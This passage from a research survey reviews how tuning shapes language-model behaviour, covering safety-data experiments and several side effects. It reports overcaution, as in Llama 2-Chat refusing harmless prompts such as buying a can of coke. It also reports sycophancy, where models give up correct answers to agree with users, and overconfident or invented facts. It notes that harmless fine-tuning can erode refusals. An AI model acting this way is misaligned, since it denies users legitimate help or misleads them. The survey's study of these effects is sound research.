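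Inherited refusals were inconsistent, however. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that Guanaco, a model tuned on part of the OpenAssistant data, gave unsafe responses to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 of 50 for a LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca. Guanaco often warned that something might be illegal and then helped anyway. Meta's testers noticed the same behaviour in early versions of Llama 2-Chat.

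Models also learned how to word refusals from their training data. MPT-7B-Chat's training data included Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness, in which the assistant sometimes evades a harmful question without declining it. Bianchi and colleagues found that MPT-7B-Chat often replied to malicious instructions with "I'm not sure what you're asking" or a request to rephrase the question. Anthropic had advised against tuning assistants directly on this data, which it had collected for training reward models.

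Zhou and colleagues wrote the answers to the 13 harmful requests in LIMA's training set, declining all or part of each request and explaining why. They then tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 24 of its responses (80 percent) safe, including six of the ten responses to prompts with malicious intent. LIMA was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit.

Zhou and colleagues did not train a version without the 13 examples, so this result doesn't show what those examples contributed. In the study that retrained only the output layer, Llama 2 models that other researchers tuned on LIMA's data scored slightly worse for toxicity than their base models. A handful of refusals may therefore not be enough to make a model reliably safe.

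### Meta's experiment with the amount of safety data

Touvron and colleagues at Meta tested how much safety data Llama 2-Chat needed. They combined the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples with 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 percent of about 100,000 safety examples. They tuned the base model on each mixture for two epochs, then scored the resulting models' answers with the separate safety and helpfulness reward models from Llama 2-Chat's training recipe.

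As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose considerably and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Touvron and colleagues suggested that helpfulness held steady because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data, so the result may not apply to a small dataset. Both scores come from Meta's own reward models, which could have the same gaps as the training data.

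The team noticed that models with more safety training answered some questions more cautiously, and measured false refusals separately. They trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on the ordinary helpfulness prompts and on 210 borderline prompts, which look harmful but are not, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. They did not count refusals for legitimate reasons, such as the model being unable to join a video call.

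False refusals became more common on both ordinary and borderline prompts as Meta added safety data. Even with all the safety data, the model falsely refused only about 0.05 percent of the ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on the borderline prompts, where words such as "bomb" could trigger a refusal. A low rate on ordinary prompts can therefore hide a serious problem with a few kinds of question.

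Meta also used a method called context distillation to produce safer training answers:

1. Meta placed a short text in front of a harmful prompt, telling the model that it was a safe and responsible assistant.
2. The model answered the combined prompt, usually more safely than it would have answered the original.
3. Meta removed the added text and trained the model to give the same answer to the original prompt.

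Where annotators had labelled the type of risk, the added text could include a template for the answer. One template, for misinformation, was to refute the false claim first and then supply evidence. When Meta applied the method to harmless prompts, the model became less helpful and refused more of them. Even on harmful prompts, the method could replace a good answer with vague warnings. Meta therefore used it only on harmful prompts, and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

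More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, law and election fraud, also tried to provoke unsafe answers, and Meta used their findings for further training. Over several rounds with the 7B model, the average number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

In the final evaluation, raters scored responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a safety violation, and a 3 meant the answer was safe but unhelpful or had another major fault. Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were comparable to or lower than those of ChatGPT, Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. A model can have a low violation rate because it says very little. Falcon's rate was close to that of Llama 2-Chat 34B, but its answers were usually only a sentence or two and often scored a 3. Falcon did much worse in multi-turn conversations. Touvron and colleagues cautioned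 that the results depended on their choice of prompts and their own content standards.

### Adding a few hundred safety examples

Bianchi and colleagues tested whether a few hundred safety examples would be enough, since few developers could collect 100,000. They took 2,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them as instructions and write safe responses, and reviewed the responses, which were mostly refusals, by hand. The researchers then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 from Alpaca and used LoRA to tune LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture.

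A separate model trained on human ratings from 0 to 4 scored how harmful the answers were, and its scores were checked against OpenAI's content moderation tool. Adding 100 safety examples to the training data made answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. At 500, safety examples were about 2.4 percent of the training data. Results were similar for all three base models.

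Other abilities hardly changed. LLaMA 7B scored 77.2 on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, when trained without safety data and 77.1 when trained with 2,000 safety examples. On the first 300 AlpacaEval requests, judged by ChatGPT, the win rate was 30.2 percent without safety data and 33.0 percent with 2,000 examples, a difference within the margin of error.

The drawback appeared on 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. With 2,000 safety examples, the model gave over-cautious responses to more than half of these prompts. Yet safety examples were only about 9 percent of its training data, a share similar to that in Meta's largest mixture. Meta's reported rate of 0.05 percent is much lower mainly because it was measured on ordinary prompts. Bianchi and colleagues' models also continued to respond to general requests.

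The form of the safety examples affected how well they worked. Models that Bianchi and colleagues trained on the original questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same questions rewritten as instructions. Mixing questions and instructions worked about as well as using instructions alone. The models evidently learned something about the phrasing of harmful requests as well as their content.

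The scoring has two weaknesses. OpenAI's models supplied both the safe responses and one of the harmfulness measures, which could favour the safety-tuned models. The researchers' own scoring model also rated some harmless answers as harmful, because its training data contained only hostile conversations. When they added 2,000 ordinary examples to that data, this error disappeared and the improvement in safety remained.

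### XSTest and over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger test for over-refusal, and the 50 harmless prompts in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* came from an early version of it. The full test has 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech, such as "kill time", while others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, or a historical event. The test also has 200 unsafe prompts. Without them, a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score. Most of the unsafe prompts were made by changing a few words of a safe one, such as "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

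The researchers tested Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-4. They ran the two open-weight models with and without a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Llama 2's original system prompt and Mistral's "guardrail" prompt both emphasise safety. Two of the researchers read each response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, such as a response that declines and then answers. The table gives percentages.

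| Model | Safe prompts: full refusal | Safe prompts: partial refusal | Unsafe prompts: full refusal | Unsafe prompts: partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B with original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B without system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct with guardrail prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct without system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 23.5 | 12.5 |
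| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 97.5 | 2.0 |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2-Chat fully or partly refused almost 60 percent of the safe prompts. When asked "Where can I buy a can of coke?", it replied that the question contained a harmful and illegal request and that it could not help anyone obtain drugs. It did worst on prompts that mention violence in a safe context, such as a game, fully refusing 24 of 25 and partly refusing the other.

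Mistral 7B Instruct answered nearly all the safe prompts but also complied fully with 64 percent of the unsafe ones. After Röttger and colleagues reported this, Mistral AI said the model was intentionally unmoderated and offered the guardrail prompt. GPT-4 had the best balance, and most of its refusals were to questions about the private details of fictional characters.

Llama 2 and Mistral differ in size, base model and tuning data, so comparing them reveals little about any particular training choice. The effect of the system prompt is much clearer, because the weights are the same with and without it. Llama 2-Chat's original system prompt more than doubled its full refusals of safe prompts. It made almost no difference on unsafe prompts, because the model refused nearly all of them even without it. Meta stopped recommending the system prompt after an early version of the study and other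 criticism appeared.

With the guardrail prompt, Mistral fully refused 87.5 percent of unsafe requests, up from 23.5 percent without it, but it also refused more safe ones. The prompt's effect was inconsistent. For example, the model refused to justify discrimination against non-binary and Romani people but complied with nearly identical requests about trans and disabled people.

Röttger and colleagues concluded that the likely cause of over-refusal is lexical overfitting, in which the model reacts to single words, such as "killing", instead of the meaning of the request. The pattern of errors fits this explanation well, but they could not check it against the tuning data, which neither Meta nor Mistral AI had published. The prompts are short English questions, some of them contrived, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users would be refused.

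They also compared their own classifications with those of a program that looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". The program ranked the models in roughly the same order but misclassified many individual responses. It classified one GPT-4 answer as a refusal because the answer opened with condolences for a dead hamster. For the guardrailed Mistral model, it detected refusals on 67 percent of the unsafe prompts, while human annotators found full or partial refusals on 96.5 percent. Refusal rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies detected refusals in the same way.

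### Over-refusal in newer Llama models

Meta tried to reduce false refusals in Llama 3 by adding borderline prompts to both the supervised data and the DPO comparisons, so that the model would learn to tell safe requests from unsafe ones that look similar. Röttger and colleagues had suggested contrasting examples of this kind. Meta's researchers tracked both false refusals and safety violations when choosing the data mixture. They found that the 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to reach comparable safety (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024)).

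Over-refusal did not disappear. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) shows Llama 3.2 1B Instruct refusing a harmless XSTest prompt, but one example does not establish how often this happens.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes a more informative experiment, in which researchers tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B on safety data with one of three kinds of response: a statement of refusal, an explanation of why the request is a problem, or both. The table shows the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that each model complied with, so higher is better.

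| Safety examples | Refusal statement only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48 | 71 | 39 |
| 512 | 32 | 75 | 37 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 71 | 36 |

When the safety data contained only refusal statements, adding more of it made over-refusal much worse, and with 2,048 examples the model complied with only 16 percent of the safe prompts. When the data contained only explanations, compliance with safe prompts stayed above 70 percent. The explanations did not reduce safety much, since no model complied with more than 6 percent of the prompts in either of two tests of harmful requests.

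The stock refusal seems to cause most of the drop in compliance, because adding an explanation to it did not bring compliance back up. One possible reason is that a stock refusal is nearly the same for every harmful request, so the model can learn to produce it in response to a single word, which would fit with lexical overfitting. An explanation, by contrast, has to refer to what the user asked for.

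These figures describe the researchers' own tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, not the chat model that Meta released. But they show that a newer base model can still over-refuse badly if its safety data consists of stock refusals, and that 250 safety examples are enough to cause this.

### Weaker refusals after tuning on harmless data

People who download a chat model often tune it further. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that this can weaken the model's refusals even if the new data is harmless and the user doesn't intend to make the model less safe. The tests included the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. To represent a user who had given no thought to safety, the researchers first searched both datasets for sensitive phrases and removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly.

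The training objective is a likely explanation. The loss in supervised tuning depends only on the new examples. If they all pair a request with a helpful answer, training makes compliance more likely, and the loss doesn't reward the model for keeping its earlier refusals. PPO, by contrast, includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Refusals may be especially easy to lose because they depend heavily on a few opening tokens, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The comparisons of base and chat models showed that these were among the tokens tuning had shifted.

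Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) found in *When Style Breaks Safety* that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmless requests in one style made it more likely to comply with harmful requests in the same style.

Counting refusals can overstate how much safety a model has lost, because a model that tries to answer a harmful request may produce something useless, especially if tuning has damaged its general abilities. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) therefore calls for judging safety in relation to what a model can do. The study tuned small Llama models on harmless datasets such as Alpaca and GSM8K. After each epoch, one classifier checked the answers for harmful content and another checked whether the model had complied.

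### Defences

The simplest defence is to include safety examples in the new tuning data, as Bianchi and colleagues did when they first tuned LLaMA. Xiao and colleagues compared this method with their own, SafeStyle, and with four other existing defences, including changes to the prompt template and to the training objective.

SafeStyle also adds a small number of safety examples, but rewrites them so that their styles match those in the new data. For example, if half the harmless requests are for a list, so are half the harmful requests that the model is trained to refuse. Each style then appears with both kinds of request, so the model can't use style as a sign that a request is harmless.

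Xiao and colleagues tested the defences on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using six styles of tuning data as well as the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. The models learned the new styles about equally well with every defence, but the researchers reported that only SafeStyle fully preserved safety. They developed SafeStyle themselves, so the result needs independent confirmation. It does agree with Bianchi and colleagues' earlier finding that safety examples work best when they have the same form as the harmful requests.

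The safety test in *When Style Breaks Safety* includes XSTest's unsafe prompts but not its safe ones, so its scores can't be used to tell whether a defence makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Adding refusals had this effect in the experiments with LLaMA and Llama 3.1. A developer who adds safety data to a later round of tuning would therefore need to test the model on both safe and unsafe prompts.

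## Measured side effects on facts, confidence, agreement and variety

Some developers deliberately added refusals to their training data, even if over-refusal came with them, but other changes in behaviour were unintended. Researchers have reported that tuned models invent facts, put too much probability on their answers, agree with users who are wrong, and give much the same reply each time. Instruction tuning, preference training or the base model could be responsible, and the four problems may have different causes.

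### Training on facts the model does not know

Training answers may contain facts that the model has not learned. If an answer names the founder of an obscure company, for example, the loss pushes the model to produce that name even though nothing in its weights connects the name with the company. After many such examples, the argument goes, the model learns to guess, giving a specific answer whether or not it has the information. Imitation data seems especially risky because ChatGPT could recall far more facts than LLaMA.

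This was mostly conjecture until Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested it on PaLM 2-S, a closed base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which answers the model already knew, they put each question into ten prompts, each with four solved examples. For each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly drawn ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 were wrong, as they were for 36 percent of the questions.

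They then tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions from different classes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new questions at the best point in training (after 5 to 10 epochs) and after 50 epochs, when the model had memorised the whole set.

| Facts in the tuning data | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 epochs | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 epochs |
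|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Only random draws ever right | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

Long training on unknown facts reduced accuracy to 55.8 percent on questions that the base model had reliably answered. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so when accuracy peaked, it had memorised few of the unknown ones and they had done little harm. Removing the unknown examples from mixed training sets hardly changed peak accuracy, but it improved accuracy after 50 epochs.

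A regression over all the mixed sets and epochs summarises the effect:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. When the model fits unknown facts that make up a tenth of the training set, its score falls by about 0.8 points. The effect was weaker for question types absent from training, where the coefficients were 3.2 for k and −3.0 for u. Learning the locations of obscure places could therefore make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

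A model that has only learned to guess when it lacks an answer should still get well-known facts right, so guessing does not fully explain these results. The drop to 55.8 percent looks more like interference, with the new facts disrupting the recall of old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence for both guessing and interference. In one study, tuned models answered unfamiliar questions the way their training data had answered unfamiliar examples, as expected if they had learned to guess. In another, newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

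Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43.0 percent right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 percent, but correct answers also fell, from 43 to about 36 percent, because the model now declined some questions it could have answered.

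The experiment used only short questions and trained one model for 50 epochs, while most developers of open-weight assistants used one to three. Ordinary instruction tuning probably did less damage of this kind. LIMA, which was trained for longer than most, may have been more exposed, though its thousand examples contained few facts.

### The same test on Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B

In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) repeated the comparison with open-weight models and questions from several sources. They counted a fact as known if the model answered at least one prompt correctly. In each pair below, the first score is for a model tuned on unknown facts and the second is for one tuned on known facts, both at the best point in training. The columns marked "examples" give scores for the same models with solved examples in the prompt, usually with written reasoning.

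| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | With examples | Mistral 7B v0.3 | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 28.3 / 40.3 | 41.6 / 43.5 | 21.2 / 36.1 | 35.4 / 38.3 |
| PopQA | 31.3 / 36.8 | 39.8 / 38.8 | 26.9 / 33.0 | 35.9 / 35.9 |
| MMLU | 34.9 / 37.5 | 54.8 / 67.6 | 28.1 / 35.6 | 55.4 / 58.5 |
| Biographies (WikiBios) | 55.5 / 58.3 | 55.2 / 58.2 | 47.3 / 49.2 | 47.9 / 50.6 |

Tuning on unknown facts gave lower scores in every test, so the effect is not limited to PaLM. The gap ranged from 15 points for Mistral 7B on EntityQuestions, the source that Gekhman and colleagues had used, to 2 or 3 points on biographies. It nearly disappeared when models tuned on EntityQuestions were tested on the full MMLU, whose questions look quite different (66.1 against 67.1 for Llama 3.1 8B).

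Adding examples to the prompt closed most of the gap on EntityQuestions and all of it on PopQA. Tuning had evidently not erased the facts, since the model could still produce them with a better prompt. But Gong and colleagues tried three sets of prompts and reported the set that worked best for the model tuned on unknown facts, which makes the remaining gap look smaller. On MMLU, adding examples widened Llama's gap from 3 points to 13, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

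Both experiments keep the base model and the training method fixed, so the supervised data must cause the differences. But the known and unknown facts may differ in other ways. Unknown facts tend to concern obscure people and places, and a model might learn less from these examples even if it had seen the facts before. The results also don't establish how much of what a released assistant makes up comes from training on unknown facts. The Berkeley team's imitation models, for example, lost accuracy on Natural Questions, but the form of their answers could explain the loss.

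### Truthful and informative answers

TruthfulQA measures a different kind of error, the repetition of popular misconceptions. Wang and colleagues used one classifier to judge whether each of 818 answers was true and another to judge whether it was informative. An evasive reply can count as true without being informative, so their main score is the percentage of answers that are both true and informative.

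| LLaMA model | Human+GPT mixture: true | Informative | Both | ShareGPT: true | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 46.3 | 98.2 | 44.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 45.3 |
| 13B | 47.0 | 94.6 | 41.6 | 68.5 | 91.2 | 60.0 |
| 30B | 53.2 | 92.8 | 46.0 | 81.4 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| 65B | 58.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 76.6 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

Among models tuned on the mixture, larger ones gave more true answers but hedged or declined more often. True answers rose by 12 points between 7B and 65B, while the combined score rose by only 4. Wang and colleagues concluded that performance on this test does not improve with size. Their conclusion fits the mixture results reasonably well but not the ShareGPT results, where the 65B model scored 18 points higher than the 7B model, with an unexplained dip at 30B.

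The choice of data mattered more than size. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca contain the same requests, but 39.9 percent of LLaMA 13B's answers were true after training on Alpaca, compared with 69.0 percent after training on GPT4-Alpaca. The share of informative answers fell from 99.9 to 87.5 percent. Training on GPT-4's answers seems to have made the model more likely both to reject misconceptions and to hedge.

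Training on a stronger model's answers can thus make a model more truthful on TruthfulQA, while the guessing argument predicts that it will make up more facts on another test. Both can be true because TruthfulQA covers topics that many web pages discuss, often wrongly. A model can do well on it by treating common claims about those topics with caution, but this habit does not help it name the founder of an obscure company.

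### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80 percent should be correct. Researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and average the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\left|\,\mathrm{acc}_g - \mathrm{conf}_g\,\right|$$

ECE stands for expected calibration error. For each group g, $n_g$ is the number of answers, $\mathrm{acc}_g$ the share that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}_g$ the average probability. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, and gives 40 answers with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. Accuracy is 0.8 in the first group, 0.1 below its confidence, and 0.6 in the second, equal to its confidence. The first group contains 60% of the answers, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06.

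According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of the method, pretrained models are often well calibrated but may lose this property after RLHF. The best-known example is GPT-4, a closed model. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version was well calibrated on part of MMLU and that later training made calibration much worse.

The training objectives may explain this. Suppose a phrase has two possible continuations, and the first is right 70 percent of the time. A base model's average loss is 0.61 if it assigns the first a probability of 0.7, but 0.93 if it assigns 0.95, so pretraining penalises overconfidence.

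Preference training does not keep a model's probabilities in line with the chance that each answer is correct. The model that maximises PPO's objective multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the reference model correctly gives answer A a 60 percent chance of being right and answer B 40 percent, the odds in favour of A are 1.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward 0.2 higher for A multiplies those odds by $e^2$, or 7.4, to about 11. The trained model then gives A a probability of 92 percent, although its chance of being right is still 60 percent.

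This makes preference training the more likely cause, but supervised tuning could contribute. A model trained for many passes over a small dataset learns to give very high probabilities to the exact answers in it, and LIMA became worse at predicting held-out answers as training went on. Tülu 2 has versions from before and after DPO, so it would allow a cleaner test than GPT-4.

Calibration concerns the model's probabilities, and an answer's wording can be a poor guide to them. The Berkeley imitation models picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone almost immediately, without any preference training. A user who sees only the text may therefore read answers that sound overconfident even when the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

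### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a shift in a model's answer towards the view the user has stated. Researchers can measure it by asking the same question with and without a user's opinion and comparing the answers. If a model answers 70 percent of questions correctly when asked plainly, and 50 percent when the user adds a wrong guess, the guess has lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. Questions with a known answer make the best test, because on matters of taste or politics some adjustment to the user may be ordinary politeness.

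In 2023, researchers at Anthropic tested Llama 2-Chat 70B and four closed assistants for sycophancy. All five were sycophantic, for instance giving up correct answers when the user challenged them. The researchers also examined human comparisons of the sort used to train reward models, and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. A reward model trained on such data would learn to score agreement highly, and PPO would then make agreement more probable.

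Raters' preferences don't explain all sycophancy, though they could explain it in Llama 2-Chat, which had heavy preference training. Anthropic's team found some sycophancy in one of its own models before reinforcement learning began. Google researchers reported the same year that instruction tuning alone increased sycophancy in PaLM models, and that larger models were more sycophantic. FLAN-style data contains no ratings, so raters' preferences can't have caused that increase.

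A base model may also have learned the pattern of agreement from its corpus, since people who reply to each other online often share a view. Tuning would then make the pattern more frequent by training the model to try to satisfy the user. Researchers were still studying how much preference training adds in 2026, when Shapira, Benade and Procaccia presented *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Measuring this effect in Llama 2-Chat would require comparing it with its supervised version, which is unreleased.

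### Less varied answers

Variety can mean that a model gives different answers when asked the same thing several times, or that its answers to different requests differ in wording and structure. Researchers measure both kinds by counting distinct word sequences or by using a separate model to compare the answers' meanings.

The arithmetic that explains overconfidence also predicts a loss of variety. If a model chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, two random draws differ 48 percent of the time. Once training has raised the probability of A to 0.92, they differ about 15 percent of the time.

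*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared the stages of training on two base models, using summarisation and instruction-following tasks. Models trained with RLHF gave significantly less varied outputs than models with only supervised tuning, but performed better on requests unlike those in their training data, so developers seemed to face a trade-off between variety and generalisation. Because the study started from the same base models and tested after each stage, its results are good evidence that preference training reduces variety beyond any reduction from supervised tuning.

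*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a manuscript from EleutherAI, distinguishes variety in a model's next-token probabilities from variety in its finished texts and reports that the supervised and reward-based stages of tuning affect the two differently. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an earlier method that increased variety by changing the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but also weakened the effect of the preference training.

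Whether users lose anything from tuning depends on the kind of variety they need. A base model's outputs vary partly because many of them are bad. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only outputs that met a quality threshold. It found that preference-trained models produced a wider range of meanings than base or supervised models, because more of their outputs were usable, though their wording and syntax varied less. A tuned model may therefore be the better choice for generating ten working programs, but perhaps not for generating ten poems in different styles.

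### Reuse of the other speaker's syntax

Tuned models also seem to repeat more of the grammar of the person they are talking to. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) studied eight pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The data came from 707 two-person English conversations in which other researchers had replaced one speaker's lines with a model's. Each model wrote at most 40 tokens per turn.

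A parser broke every turn into grammatical rules. For example, "The reader reviewed the paper" uses the rules that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and that a noun phrase consists of an article and a noun. Eberstadt measured what share of the rules in the human's turn also appeared in the reply. Base models reused 14 to 17 percent of them and tuned models 19 to 26 percent. The tuned model reused more than the base model in all eight pairs. If tuning had no effect, the chance of all eight pairs differing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8 percent.

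Further comparisons changed the interpretation. An odds ratio above 1 means that tuning increased the quantity.

| Comparison of tuned with base models | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Reuse of rules from the preceding turn | 1.56 |
| Extra reuse compared with an unrelated turn | 0.73 |
| Reuse with the number of rules in the reply held constant | 0.60 |
| The same, only for replies of comparable size | 0.66 |

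Tuned models wrote replies that used more grammatical rules, so more of those rules matched the preceding turn by chance. Their replies also overlapped more with turns from unrelated conversations. Among replies with the same number of rules, the base models reused more from the preceding turn. The raw increase in overlap therefore comes largely from the amount of grammatical structure in the replies, much as longer answers inflated win rates on AlpacaEval.

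The adjusted figures don't show that tuning suppresses imitation either, because the amount of structure in a reply is itself a result of tuning. Eberstadt treats the adjustment as descriptive, not causal. The tuned model's reply was closer in meaning to the preceding turn in all eight pairs, though some of that similarity may come from staying on topic.

### Tuning different base models on each other's data

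Eberstadt acknowledges that her pairs can't show which part of training caused the difference. A released chat model usually differs from its base in instruction data, preference training, safety data and chat template all at once. Each pair also has only one base model, so we can't tell whether the same tuning would have had the same effect on another. Adding more pairs makes it more certain that a difference exists but solves neither problem.

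Research on cognitive biases shows that comparing tuned models with their base versions can be misleading. An earlier study found that tuned models had stronger biases of this kind, which are systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have described in people, and suggested that instruction tuning was the source. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested that explanation by swapping the tuning data between two base models.

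They measured 32 biases by giving a model two versions of a question. To test anchoring, for example, one version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74 percent. The bias score is the difference between the answers, scaled between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model errs in the same direction as people.

The base models were the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B. The developers had tuned OLMo on the Tülu 2 data and T5 on the Flan collection. The table shows scores for the certainty effect (a preference for sure outcomes) and belief bias (a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable).

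| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Most of the base models' scores are close to zero, so tuning appears to have created the biases. The opposite signs in the first two rows would then seem to come from the different tuning datasets. If so, OLMo tuned on Flan should behave like the tuned T5, and T5 tuned on Tülu 2 should behave like the tuned OLMo.

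Itzhak and colleagues tuned OLMo and T5 base models on each of two datasets, repeating each combination three times with different random seeds. On the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments, most OLMo models scored negative and most T5 models scored positive, whichever dataset they were tuned on.

The researchers compared all 32 biases at once by treating each model's scores as a point in space and testing which grouping put similar models together. They used the silhouette score, which compares a model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group and has a maximum of 1. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, by tuning data 0.028 and at random 0.014. The pattern was the same in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned on Tülu 2 or ShareGPT.

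Itzhak and colleagues concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining. The base model clearly mattered more than the tuning data, but even grouping by base model separated the models only weakly, with a score of 0.104. In a more detailed analysis of individual scenarios, grouping by tuning data was also better than chance. The researchers suggest that a base model has latent biases that tuning brings out, which would explain the near-zero scores before tuning. If so, tuning contributes to the visible bias, while the base model largely determines its direction.

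The swap can't show that pretraining text is responsible for the biases, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size. The researchers used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have preserved more of the base model's behaviour than full tuning would have. This is less of a concern because the Llama 2 and Mistral models had full tuning. None of the swapped datasets contained preference comparisons, so RLHF or DPO might still change the biases in ways that instruction data did not.
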